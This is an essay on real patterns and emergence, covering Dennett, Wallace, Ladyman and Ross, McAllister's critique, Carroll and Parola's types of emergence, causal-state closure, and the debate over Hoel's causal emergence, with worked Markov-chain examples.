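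Dennett thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has also found a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. This is too strong as a general claim, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The sign is a better case because the restaurant owner can change the words and see whether the crowd changes. The philosopher James Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, denies that gliders are genuinely causal, because the mechanism that drives them is hidden in whatever computer is running the game. Gliders do count as causal under Woodward's interventionist test, since deleting one would change what happens to the eater in its path. This disagreement is much like the one over Kim's argument, which was about desires.

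### Short descriptions and good predictions

Dennett treats compressing data and predicting it as closely connected, because he thinks a prediction can succeed only if there is some order to exploit, and nothing in a completely random series is predictable. An efficient code uses log₂(1/q) bits for an outcome to which it assigns probability q, so better probabilities make the message shorter. Suppose a guesser assigns a probability of 75% to the colour that bar code predicts for each dot. A dot that matches the prediction then takes 0.42 bits, and one that doesn't takes 2 bits. At 25% noise the average is 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the frame, which is the figure in the table.

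A short description of data we already have may be useless for predicting new data. If a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row, "thirty heads" describes the run concisely, but the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. The run has a pattern in Dennett's sense, but the pattern is not projectible, meaning it does not support correct predictions about new cases.

A pattern can also predict well without shortening the description of the data at hand. At 40% noise, describing the frame using bar code takes 914 bits, so the pattern fails Dennett's test, although someone who used it to guess the colours would be right six times out of ten. In a frame of 9,000 dots with the same noise, the description would take about 8,780 bits and the pattern would pass, because the rule has to be stated only once. Whether a weak pattern counts as real therefore depends on how much data one looks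 at. Dennett describes a frame as a window on a much larger world of data, which suggests that the test should be applied to that larger world.

In Conway's Game of Life, the starting grid and the rule together determine everything that will ever happen on the grid, so they already describe its history very briefly without mentioning gliders. Talking about gliders may shorten the description of the starting grid a little, but it mainly reduces the computation needed to predict what happens. When Dennett calls the compression achieved by the chess player's point of view "stupendous", he is comparing a few moments' thought with an enormous calculation.

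Compression, projectibility and saved effort usually go together, but they are different properties, and later versions of the theory choose between them. Dennett himself was less strict. He allowed that two people could use different patterns in the same data, one simple and rough, the other complicated and accurate, and that both could be real if both gave better predictions than chance. He also did not require a real pattern to match the process that produced it. He made a further set of frames by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpening the contrast, and the result looked much like bar code. He thought it could be rational to describe both sets as bar code even if one knew that different processes had made them.

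### Tigers and physically possible devices

David Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, applied Dennett's idea to the whole of science. His slogan is that "a tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger". He imagines a zoologist who wants to predict how tigers hunt. In principle, the most reliable method would be to treat the tigers and their surroundings as molecules, but this would mean solving about 10³⁵ equations at once. Describing the cells instead makes the job easier but leads to an occasional mistake. Describing tigers, deer, grass and camouflage makes it easier still, and the added risk of error is again small.

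Wallace gives the name "Dennett's criterion" to the principle that a macro-object is a pattern, and that whether the pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially how well they explain and how reliably they predict. Phonons, the packets of vibration in a crystal, meet this standard. Physicists can create and destroy them, detect them by bouncing neutrons off them, and in some cases time their flight. Wallace also used the criterion to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the "worlds" are patterns in the quantum state and don't appear in the theory's axioms.

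Unlike Dennett's test, Wallace's criterion does not count bits, and it requires explanation as well as prediction. Wallace thinks a complete list of molecular trajectories would not explain why a tiger eats a deer, because nearly everything in it would be irrelevant. A zoological explanation depends on the tiger being strong and carnivorous, but would work just as well if the tiger's insides were different.

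Usefulness is a more awkward foundation than compressibility because a theory is useful to somebody for some purpose, whereas whether a frame has a description shorter than 900 bits does not depend on anyone's interests. It would be strange if tigers became real when zoologists learned to predict them. Wallace could answer that what counts is how useful a theory would be, and that this depends on the tigers. But he has since raised a deeper worry. If "real" means "exists", he argues, then even the patterns we dismiss as mere patterns exist, since we have to refer to them to dismiss them. If it means only that treating the pattern as real is useful, then nothing in scientific practice distinguishes someone who calls fluids real from someone who just uses the theory of fluids.

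Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a definition that did not depend on human purposes. Their 2007 version has three requirements:

- The pattern must be projectible.
- A model of it must encode information about at least one pattern in the data more economically than a bit map does.
- No physically possible device could predict that same pattern from some other real pattern at lower cost.

They measure the resources a description requires by logical depth, roughly the computing time needed to generate the data from a compact description, so saving computing time counts as well as saving bits. The last requirement is that a real pattern be indispensable. A description of the atoms in the box of fluid doesn't make the fluid dispensable, because predicting the flow from the atoms takes far more computing. A theory that predicted everything the theory of fluids does with less computing would make the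 fluid dispensable.

The definition refers to physically possible devices, so it does not depend on human limitations. A pattern that only a Martian's instruments could detect may still be real, but one that no possible instrument could detect is not. Ladyman and Ross apply the definition to every level, including the lowest one known. They count electrons as real patterns too, so they do not need a bottom level of things that are real in some other way. This avoids the difficulty Wallace raised for people who believe in atoms but not fluids.

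Tyler Millhouse has proposed a further restriction, which the website Geometry Matters summarises. The more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. This helps with the chess player in the Life world, because somebody with a long enough dictionary could translate any large patch of flickering cells into a game of chess, by adding an entry for each move after seeing the cells. Such a dictionary would be about as long as the game itself, whereas the dictionary for a real chess computer is short and continues to work for moves that nobody has seen yet.

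### Does every pattern have an equal claim?

The philosopher James McAllister doubts that any of these tests can separate real patterns from spurious ones. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, begins with what scientists do when they find a pattern in a series of measurements. They divide the data E into a pattern A and a remainder R, which they call noise:

E(x) = A(x) + R(x).

The arithmetic works for any A, since R is defined as the difference, so any data set can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways.

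Scientists often divide the same data in several ways and take every result seriously. McAllister's example is the height of the sea surface around the world. The sea is about twenty kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, and oceanographers attribute this ellipsoidal shape to the Earth's rotation. They attribute broad hills and valleys on the ellipsoid to the uneven distribution of mass in the crust and mantle. The surface near Iceland, for example, is some 150 metres higher than near Sri Lanka. Smaller differences come from tides, currents, winds, air pressure and the density of the water. The sea is about twenty centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. An oceanographer studying the ellipsoid can treat all the other variation as noise, while a colleague will find signals in it.

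A large remainder is therefore no reason to reject a pattern, and neither is a remainder that has patterns of its own. McAllister makes the same point in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2009) about the microwave radiation that reaches Earth from all over the sky. Cosmologists have found at least five patterns in it, from a uniform glow at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero to fluctuations of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, and each has its own explanation. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who first detected the radiation, had been studying radio waves reflected by satellites and at first regarded all of it as noise. Similarly, astronomers used to ignore the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, until Elizabeth Griffin used the old records to trace ozone levels through the twentieth century.

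McAllister sets two conditions for any test of which patterns are real. The test must not require us to already know what structures the world contains, and it must not depend on our choices or preferences. He argues that none of the proposed tests meets them.

McAllister's case against projectibility starts from the fact that every pattern is present in every data set with some amount of noise. Suppose two patterns, P and Q, each fit an old set of measurements with 10% noise. In a new set, P again has 10% noise but Q has 30%. McAllister says scientists have only learned that Q is noisier than they thought, though most of them would say that Q had failed. To call Q unreal, they would need a reason to think that patterns stop being real above a particular noise level, and any such level would be arbitrary. He also imagines a data set containing every observation anybody will ever make. Nothing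 would be left to predict, and the order in which people had collected the data could hardly matter.

McAllister argues against using economy of description to test whether a pattern is real. He supposes that some structure in the world causes pattern P, nothing causes pattern Q, and P gives the shorter description of the data. He then changes the other causes at work in the experiment, so that the noise hides P and Q gives the shorter description. The structure behind P is still there, but Q now does better on the test. He concludes that compression depends too much on the accidental features of a data set to show what is real.

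He has two complaints about Ladyman and Ross's definition. The first is that it refers to physically possible devices, so it relies on physics and therefore on existing beliefs about what the world contains. The second is that it disqualifies any pattern that has a more efficient rival. He thinks this allows at most one real pattern in each data set, and that the only reason for the limit is convenience.

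McAllister's positive argument is that the world causes the whole of every measurement, so something in the world must cause each component of it. Every pattern is therefore evidence of some structure, and if any pattern is real, they all are. He suspects that the world contains as many structures as there are patterns in the data. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), he had earlier used the same multiplicity of patterns to argue instead that investigators stipulate which ones count.

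Dennett never answered the 2026 version, which appeared in a collection about his essay. He had planned to respond briefly to each chapter, but Millhouse, one of the editors, explains in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett died before he could.

### Components without causes

McAllister's positive argument seems mistaken. Suppose a shop takes £100 in a day. This equals £1,000,000 in sales minus £999,900 in refunds. The day's customers caused the total, but it does not follow that anyone caused a million pounds of sales. Similarly, an analyst could split the heights of the sea into the skyline of the Alps and a remainder. The remainder would contain the same skyline upside down, and both copies would be there only because the analyst had added one and subtracted the other.

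McAllister recognises that removing a pattern from data can leave its inverse in the remainder. In 2009 he mentioned that subtracting a sine curve from steady data leaves an upside-down sine curve. But the patterns he draws from science do not leave an inverse. When oceanographers remove the ellipsoid, they find hills and valleys in the remainder, not an upside-down ellipsoid.

We can draw the same distinction using minimum description length. If we propose a random series of 900 dots as the pattern in one of Dennett's frames, stating the series takes 900 bits, and listing the exceptions takes another 900 because about half of the dots will be wrong. The total is twice the length of the bit map. McAllister is right that every frame "contains" this series in his sense, but that sense is so weak that we learn nothing about a frame from the fact that it contains a pattern.

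McAllister's argument against economy has a similar weakness. For Q to give the shorter description of the new data, the data must resemble Q. If they resemble it because McAllister has rearranged the causes, then those causes produce Q, and he can no longer say that nothing does. If they resemble it by chance, the resemblance should disappear when he repeats the experiment. The argument does show that enough noise can hide a real cause in a particular data set, but Dennett accepted this. He knew that his program had put bar code into the noisiest frame, but he was unwilling to speak of a pattern that nobody could possibly discern. Dennett meant his test to find patterns in data, and McAllister judges it as a test for the causes behind them.

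### New data and the level of chance

McAllister's reply to projectibility is harder to dismiss, because any threshold such as 10% noise would be arbitrary. But nobody has to choose the 50% level, which is the error rate of random guessing. Suppose someone takes a whole frame with 25% noise, speckle included, as the pattern. It fits that frame perfectly, but on a new frame from the same program it will be wrong 37.5% of the time, while bar code will again be wrong 25% of the time. A random series will be wrong about 50% of the time on every new frame, so calling it "present with 50% noise" means that knowing it doesn't help predict the dots.

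For measurements like the height of the sea, the corresponding test is whether subtracting the pattern reduces the variation. Subtracting the ellipsoid removes most of the variation, while subtracting the shape of the Alps would add to it. Dennett required only that predictions be better than chance, which is a baseline not set by convention.

Scientists can also test a pattern when their data are every observation ever made, by fitting it to half of the observations and checking it against the other half. McAllister is right that the order of collection is irrelevant. The test only requires observations that scientists did not use to find the pattern. A pattern that fits only chance features of one half will do badly on the other.

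However, some spurious patterns pass these tests. One example is bar code with the colours of fifty randomly chosen dots reversed. On new frames with 25% noise, this altered pattern is wrong only about 28% of the time, far better than chance. Over three or more frames, it also gives a shorter description than the bit map, because the fifty changes need to be stated only once. It therefore counts as real by Dennett's test, as do a vast number of similar variations, and McAllister has a point here. The natural objection is that the altered pattern predicts only because most of it is bar code.

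Ladyman and Ross's third requirement captures this complaint. Plain bar code is simpler than the altered version and predicts everything the altered version gets right by more than luck, so the altered version is dispensable. McAllister objects that only one pattern per data set could survive, but this does not seem to follow from their definition. A pattern has to carry information about at least one thing that no simpler pattern can predict. The ellipsoid is simpler to state than the hills and valleys, but it cannot predict the difference between Iceland and Sri Lanka, so both can be real.

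McAllister's complaint about relying on physics applies to any use of background knowledge. Woodward pointed out that nobody approaches data without assumptions. A chemist measuring the melting point of lead, for example, expects a single value and treats scatter as error. McAllister answered that the evidence for this expectation is itself a pattern in earlier data, so the same question arises about that pattern. This would be a serious problem if every assumption had to be proved before anyone could use it, but new data could have contradicted the chemist's expectation at any time and have not. McAllister's first condition requires a method that works for someone who knows nothing about the world, and no scientist starts from there.

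### Independent measurements

A pattern can hold up in new data of the same kind without revealing its source. Radio astronomers used to detect signals, which they named perytons, that resembled fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio waves from other galaxies. *What's the Signal?* reports that researchers traced the perytons to a microwave oven, and that the signals stopped once nobody was allowed to use it while the telescope was working. The perytons made a stronger and more stable pattern than the real bursts do. McAllister could fairly say that they had a cause in the world like any other pattern. But the astronomers could not tell from the pattern's strength or recurrence whether that cause was a distant galaxy or a microwave oven, and they found out by interfering with the oven.

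Ladyman generalises this kind of check. He holds that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of measurement detect it, and he calls this triangulation. His main example is the atom. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin determined Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, by several unrelated methods. The results agreed, which persuaded Henri Poincaré, until then a prominent sceptic. Geologists proposed moving continental plates to explain the distribution of rocks and fossils, and came to accept them after finding matching evidence in the magnetism of the ocean floor.

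McAllister cites the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid as an example of noise that turned out to contain information. This jiggling provides one way to calculate Avogadro's number. The example supports Ladyman more than McAllister, because the component that physicists attributed to molecular collisions implied a particular value for the number, which other experiments could have contradicted. An arbitrary component of the data would imply nothing about the results of any other experiment.

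McAllister rejected this appeal to agreement between different data sets in earlier work. He could say that each new data set also contains every possible pattern, and that deciding when two results agree requires another arbitrary threshold. But the more precise and independent the measurements are, the less plausible it is that they agree by accident, wherever we set the threshold. Triangulation cannot prove that the results have a common cause, just as new data cannot prove that a law will hold tomorrow. But it does give us a reason, which McAllister says we lack, to treat some patterns differently from others.

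Triangulation is too demanding to be part of the definition of a real pattern. A glider appears only in the states of cells on a grid, so no second kind of instrument could detect it. Ladyman concludes that the Game of Life is in some respects a misleading model of science. It has a known bottom level, it provides only one kind of data, and the cells can restore any detail that its higher levels leave out. Higher-level laws in science are rougher, such as the gas laws, which use three quantities to describe a system with about 10²³ degrees of freedom and hold only approximately, when conditions change slowly enough.

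The fluid in Wallace's box passes all of these tests. Its equations predict new cases with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to follow the atoms, and an engineer can measure its density by weighing a sample, by timing the vibrations of a tube filled with it, or by finding how much gamma radiation it absorbs. The total mass in every third cell does much worse. When the fluid is moving, the next value of the total depends on flows between neighbouring cells, which can't be worked out from the total. When the fluid is still, the total stays the same, but the ordinary density already predicts that. Dennett and his successors can therefore explain why physicists take the fluid seriously and ignore the total, but they have not explained why a few smooth functions should be enough to predict what 10²⁴ atoms will do.

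## When can a higher level predict without the lower-level details?

An engineer who knows the density, temperature and flow throughout Wallace's box of fluid can work out what they will be a moment later without knowing where any of the atoms are. Carroll and Parola give the condition that makes this possible. There are two ways to get from the present microstate to a future macrostate. One is to apply the lower-level law to the microstate and then coarse-grain the result. The other is to coarse-grain first and then apply the higher-level law to the macrostate. The higher level can stand on its own if both ways always give the same answer:

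Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a)),

where a is the microstate, Φ is the coarse-graining, and E and F are the lower-level and higher-level laws that carry a state forward by one step. Mathematicians say that coarse-graining and evolving commute. A higher level that meets the condition is closed, meaning that its own present state predicts its future as well as the microstate does.

Most ways of discarding information fail this test. Astronomers can ignore the state of some 10⁵⁰ atoms and predict the Earth's orbit from six numbers, the position and momentum of its centre of mass, together with the same six for the Sun and each of the other planets. But someone who recorded the position of every particle in the solar system and discarded only the momenta would keep half of the data and be unable to predict where anything would go.

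The fluid's behaviour can be predicted without tracking individual molecules because their collisions quickly scramble almost every detail in a cell of fluid but cannot create or destroy mass, momentum or energy. The totals of these quantities in a cell change only through flows to or from its neighbours, so they change slowly and depend mainly on the averages nearby.

Carroll and Parola also require the coarse-graining to stay the same over time, because otherwise any grouping would pass. Suppose someone divides the possible microstates of the box into "red" and "blue" by tossing a coin for each one. At each later moment, they redefine "red" to cover whatever the original red microstates have turned into. Under Newton's laws, two different microstates never turn into the same one, so the law "red stays red" will never fail. But nobody could tell whether the box was red without following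 all the atoms, so the law would save no work and predict nothing new.

### Types of emergence

Carroll and Parola classify emergence by how higher-level states relate to lower-level ones, with types numbered from 0 to 3. Philosophers often define emergent behaviour instead as novel or surprising, which depends on the observer.

Type 0, or featureless emergence, requires only that the two operations commute, so the lower level need not have parts. The paper's example is the way classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics. Because of entanglement, the quantum state of several particles does not generally divide into a separate state for each particle. But when the particles are heavy and each one's wave function is narrow compared with the distances over which the forces vary, their average positions and momenta very nearly obey Newton's laws.

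In Type 1, or local, emergence, each higher-level part consists of particular lower-level parts that are near one another. A cell of fluid, for example, consists of the molecules inside it, though these may change over time. Carroll and Parola call the emergence direct if a short formula gives the macrostate, as it does for density. They call it incompressible if the map from microstate to macrostate is little more than a list, as with the glider in the Game of Life, which is hard to define more briefly than by showing which cells are on. Incompressible emergence is the kind that tends to surprise people, but how much the map can be shortened does not depend on their surprise.

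Type 2 emergence is nonlocal. A treaty can change how governments behave, but no particular clump of atoms is the treaty. A simpler case, which Carroll and Parola take from Simon DeDeo, is the jerk a passenger feels when a lift starts or stops. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it depends on the present state of the motor and the cable as well as that of the passenger's own atoms.

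Type 3, augmented emergence, is a version of strong emergence. The higher level has new variables that the microstate does not fix, so one microstate may go with several macrostates and there is no coarse-graining map. Some theories of consciousness have this form. In the other types, the microstate determines everything at the higher level, so it makes sense to ask whether a particular map commutes with the laws.

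### A chain with three states

This question is easiest to answer for a small system governed by chance, such as a Markov chain, in which the present state alone fixes the probability of each possible next state. The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* gives the example of Snakes and Ladders, where the odds for the next square depend only on the player's current square.

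Consider a chain with only three states, which changes at each step with these probabilities:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Now merge A and B into a single macrostate M. The states A and B behave quite differently, since A often turns into B while B rarely turns into A. But both move to C with probability 0.2. If the probabilities of being in A, B and C now are a, b and c, the probability of being in C at the next step is

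0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6c = 0.2(a + b) + 0.6c,

which depends on a and b only through their sum, the probability of being in M. The higher level therefore has a law of its own. M moves to C with probability 0.2, C moves to M with probability 0.4, and otherwise each stays as it is. The law also works over longer periods. Starting from M, it gives a probability of 0.28 of being in C after two steps, and the full table gives 0.28 whether the chain starts in A or in B.

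A and B are the only two states that can be merged to give a closed level. Merging B and C fails because they differ in how often they move to A, and merging A and C fails because they differ in how often they move to B.

A small change is enough to destroy it. If B instead moves to A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of moving from M to C is 0.2 when the chain is in A and 0.5 when it is in B, so knowing only that the chain is in M leaves out relevant information. The chain's history at the higher level helps a little, but no amount of it can replace knowing whether the chain is in A or B. If the chain has just arrived from C, it is equally likely to be in A or B, and the probability of moving back to C is 0.35. If it then stays in M for another step, B becomes slightly more likely than A and the probability rises to 0.36. The longer it stays, the closer the probability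 gets to 0.37.

### Causal states

In the altered chain, the present macrostate is not enough for the best possible prediction from the higher level. The physicist James Crutchfield developed a general method, computational mechanics, for finding what information is enough. It treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group of equivalent histories is a causal state. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form what Crutchfield called an ε-machine, the simplest model that predicts the process as well as its past allows.

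The original chain has three causal states, A, B and C, because each gives different odds for what comes next. An observer who sees only M and C needs two. After the change to B's row, the full chain still has three causal states, but the sequence of Ms and Cs has infinitely many, because each extra step in M slightly changes the probability of moving to C. A badly chosen higher level can thus be harder to predict from its own past than the lower level it was meant to simplify.

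*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses causal states to explain what it means for a level to run independently of its details. Its model is software. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what the electrons in the transistors are doing. The paper defines three kinds of closure to address when a natural system has a level like this.

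A level has information closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the lower level's past does. In symbols, with X for the lower-level process and Z for the higher-level one,

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

A higher level is causally closed if two ways of sorting histories give states that match one to one. First, we sort the higher level's histories by what they imply about its future, which gives its ordinary causal states. Second, we sort the lower level's histories by what they imply about the higher level's future, which gives every lower-level difference that helps predict that future. The two sets of states match in the original three-state chain, where both consist of M and C, but not in the altered chain, where the difference between A and B helps predict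 the higher level's future but can't be detected at that level.

Rosas and colleagues prove that information closure and causal closure always occur together, although one concerns prediction and the other concerns which differences have effects. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure in terms of control. A programmer who changes a line of code reliably changes what the hardware does, without knowing anything about individual electrons. This control is guaranteed only if the lower-level description leaves out no hidden influence. Otherwise, closure shows only that the higher level predicts as well as the lower-level data do, which may not be enough for control.

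Their third kind, computational closure, holds when merging states of the lower level's ε-machine gives the higher level's ε-machine. A scientist could then find the higher-level theory by coarse-graining the lower-level one instead of working from the higher-level data. For macrostates that depend only on the present microstate, information closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a machine might display one coin toss at every tick, having already made and stored the next one. Anyone watching the display sees a series of independent fair tosses, which has a single causal state. Merging all the machine's states gives that state, so the display is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because someone who looked inside could predict every toss.

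The merged states A and B have a property that mathematicians had already studied in Markov chains under the name strong lumpability. Rosas and colleagues show that a process has causally closed levels exactly where its causal states are strongly lumpable, so researchers can use existing algorithms to search for those levels.

Closure is easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. If we merge all the microstates into one macrostate, the higher level predicts its own future perfectly because its state never changes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that this case passes any test of consistency between levels. A source of pure noise also passes, since knowing the rest of the system does not help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing ε-machines. The single macrostate and the noise each have a machine with only one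 state, so neither level performs any computation. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy is a closed level, but they have the same machine and count as one computation.

### Nearly closed levels

Few levels outside mathematics and engineering are perfectly closed, and the fluid level is not. Suppose that heat has been spreading through a still fluid from the warm end of the box to the cool end. Reversing every molecule's velocity at the same instant would leave the density and temperature of every cell unchanged. But Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so the molecules would retrace their paths and the warm end would grow warmer again. The same macrostate can therefore have different futures. Microstates like this are a tiny proportion of those that share the macrostate, so the law that heat spreads holds in practice. Carroll and Parola accordingly allow a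 higher-level law to hold to a certain precision, or with a certain probability, and only within a certain domain.

We can measure how far a level falls short of information closure by subtracting the information it gives about its own future from the information the lower level gives about that future. In the long run, the altered three-state chain spends about 25% of its time in A, 28% in B and 47% in C. With those proportions, knowing the exact state gives 0.080 bits of information about whether the chain will be in M or C at the next step. Knowing only the macrostate gives 0.042 bits, so the gap is 0.038 bits per step. Adding the higher level's earlier history barely narrows it. In the original chain both figures are 0.113 bits, so the gap is zero.

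A gap of 0.038 bits is small in absolute terms, but it is almost half of the predictable information about the next macrostate. The same chain can therefore look nearly closed or far from closed, depending on whether we report the gap itself or its share of that information. Rizi describes the practical task as choosing a tolerance and a measure of error, then looking for the map that minimizes the error. The tolerance depends on what the prediction is for. An engineer designing a water main can accept errors that would ruin a measurement of tiny particles jiggling in a droplet. But once we fix the map and the measure of error, the size of the error depends on the system.

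### Can a higher level do better than the lower one?

The state of a closed level predicts that level's future as well as the lower-level details do. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made the stronger claim that a higher level can sometimes be more informative than a complete description of the lower one. He calls this effect causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016) develops the idea from his 2013 work with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi.

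His measure is effective information. Imagine an experimenter who puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the state the experimenter chose:

effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the starting state).

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. Effective information is high when each state has a definite effect that no other state shares. Noise lowers it, as does what Hoel calls degeneracy, where several states have the same effect. Hoel (2021) illustrates this with a light switch in *A primer on causal emergence*. If the bulb is always on when the switch is up and off when it is down, the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is up, the effective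 information falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

Now take a system with four states. Three of them move at random among themselves, each going to any of the three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays as it is. If the experimenter starts equally often in each state, all four are equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the next state is 2 bits. Given one of the three restless states, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Given the fixed state it is zero. The lower level therefore scores

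2 − (¾ × 1.58) = 0.81 bits.

Merging the three restless states into one macrostate leaves two macrostates, and the system always stays in the one it starts in. An experimenter who starts the system equally often in each gets a full bit of information. By Hoel's measure, causal relationships are stronger at the higher level than at the lower level.

Hoel sees nothing mysterious in this, because the higher level supervenes on the lower one and anyone could derive its behaviour from the lower one. He compares the gain to error correction, in which an engineer encodes a message so that noise on the line cannot change one group of signals into another. Similarly, noise moves the system among the three restless states but never out of that group, so the noise does not affect the macrostate.

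### One experiment or two?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the two scores come from different experiments. Starting equally often in the four microstates means starting in the merged macrostate three-quarters of the time. Starting equally often in the two macrostates means starting in the fixed microstate half of the time. If we use the same experiment at both levels, the advantage disappears:

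| Weights on the four microstates | Lower-level score | Weights on the two macrostates | Higher-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | ¾, ¼ | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | ½, ½ | 1 bit |

Hoel's comparison takes the lower-level score from the top row and the higher-level score from the bottom row. Aaronson calls the result a matter of normalization. He adds that, with the same experiment at both levels, someone who knows the microstate can predict at least as much as someone who knows only the macrostate, because they can work out the macrostate from the microstate.

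Aaronson's own example has eight states and no noise. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, while state 8 stays as it is. The lower level scores 0.54 bits, and merging the first seven states raises the score to 1 bit. The lower level would also score 0.54 bits if the system moved at random among the first seven states. In both cases, the next state shows only whether the system started in state 8, and an experimenter who chooses all starting states with equal probability starts there one time in eight. If the system instead had 999 states among which it moved at random and one fixed state, the lower level would score about 0.01 bits. The states would still divide into two groups, and the higher level would still score 1 bit.

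Hoel replied in 2021 that Aaronson's rule would make ordinary experiments absurd. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we try it up and down equally often. If we had to weight each position by its number of microstates, we would need to know about the switch's atoms before we could say anything about its effect on the bulb. Hoel argues that this weighting puts microscale information into macroscale interventions, where it doesn't belong.

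This is a good reason to test a switch by setting it on and off equally often, but it does not show that the lower level is missing anything. An experimenter with full control of the four microstates could start the system in the fixed microstate half of the time and get a full bit without merging any states. Hoel is right that the two levels suggest different experiments. Their scores differ for that reason, not because the lower-level law fails to predict an effect. Aaronson accepts ordinary higher-level causes, such as an itch making him scratch his nose. He objects only to the idea that they should trouble a reductionist.

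The philosopher Joe Dewhurst objects in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) that effective information measures how well a description supports explanation and control, and does not detect new causal powers. Any intervention on the macrostate is also an intervention on the microstate, so the same physical process takes place however we describe it. He suggests reading Hoel's measure as a way of finding real patterns in Ladyman and Ross's sense, since it identifies descriptions that leave out detail and still give reliable predictions. Such a measure would still be useful, especially for deciding when a science such as psychology or biology should use its own vocabulary.

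Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the way Hoel builds the higher level. His method allows a macrostate to include microstates with very different effects, and averages those effects with equal weight. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL and LDL, which affect the heart in opposite ways, so an instruction to raise it is ambiguous until we know which kind to raise. A referee answered that combining opposite effects should lower the score on Hoel's measure, so the measure would tend to avoid such groupings. But the measure does not rule them out, and the averaging settles the ambiguity by a convention unrelated to how the interventions would be carried out.

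The second complaint in *Causal Emergence* is that coarse-graining and running the system for several steps do not commute under Hoel's method. In the altered three-state chain, if we average A and B equally, M moves to C with probability 0.35, and the higher-level law gives a probability of 0.438 of being in C after two steps. Following the full table for two steps from the same equal mixture gives 0.445. *Causal Emergence* attributes the discrepancy to the averaging and the uniform distribution, which Hoel adds from outside the system. The discrepancy cannot arise at a closed level, because all the microstates in a macrostate have the same effect on the next macrostate, so it makes no difference how we average them.

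### Causal emergence without the size term

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory in response to the criticism of uniform distributions and to other problems. The old measure multiplied two things together:

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n,

where n is the number of states. Determinism is 1 when every state has a single definite effect and 0 when the effects are completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when effects are spread evenly over all the states and 1 when every state leads to the same one. The new theory drops log₂ n and scores each level by determinism minus degeneracy alone, so that a perfect level scores 1 whatever its size.

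The size term sometimes hid cases of causal emergence that Hoel wanted to count. In one of his examples, eight states form two groups of four, and the states in each group are interchangeable. The effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so the old theory found no causal emergence. The new score is one-third for the lower level and 1 for the higher level. The lower level's score rises as the individual states become more likely to stay as they are, and the higher level has no advantage when all eight are perfectly stable.

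The new version also credits each level with whatever it adds to the score, moving up from the lowest level, instead of searching for a single best level. Several levels of a brain or a computer can therefore contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible grouping, comparing each one with the best of the finer groupings beneath it. A system with five states has 52 possible groupings, and in the paper's example only five of them, including the ungrouped system, add to the score. The largest contribution comes from the grouping a person would probably pick, which separates the system's starting states, the states it cycles through and its end states.

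Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each level, but says that causal emergence no longer depends on it. He and Renzo Comolatti had already tested more than a dozen measures of causation in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). All of them gave higher values at the higher level of a simple model when the lower level was noisy enough, and the choice of distribution made relatively little difference. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that these measures, which include proposals by philosophers and by Judea Pearl, draw on the same two ideas, that a cause should be sufficient for its effect and that it should be necessary for it.

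The four-state system confirms that the new score survives Aaronson's objection. If we use the weights ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, so that both levels face the same experiment, the lower level scores 0.5 and the higher level scores 1. The scores differ because both levels carry one bit, and the score divides this by the number of bits each level could have carried, which is two for four states and one for two. The higher level therefore uses its states more efficiently, which is a real advantage in a description and may well be what scientists want from one. But the higher level gives no information about the system's future that the lower level lacks, and calling its advantage "causal" claims more than the arithmetic shows.

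The higher level's gain in efficiency also depends on the lower level being noisy or degenerate. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes if every microstate has a definite effect that no other microstate shares. Under Newton's laws, the atoms in a sealed box meet this condition, so the lower level already has a perfect score and the fluid description cannot improve on it. Hoel answers that such perfection is possible only for a closed model of the universe, where nobody is outside to intervene, and that most causal models in science contain noise. This describes scientific practice fairly, but it makes causal emergence depend on how much the lower-level model leaves out, and the case for taking fluids seriously should not depend on whether atoms move at random.

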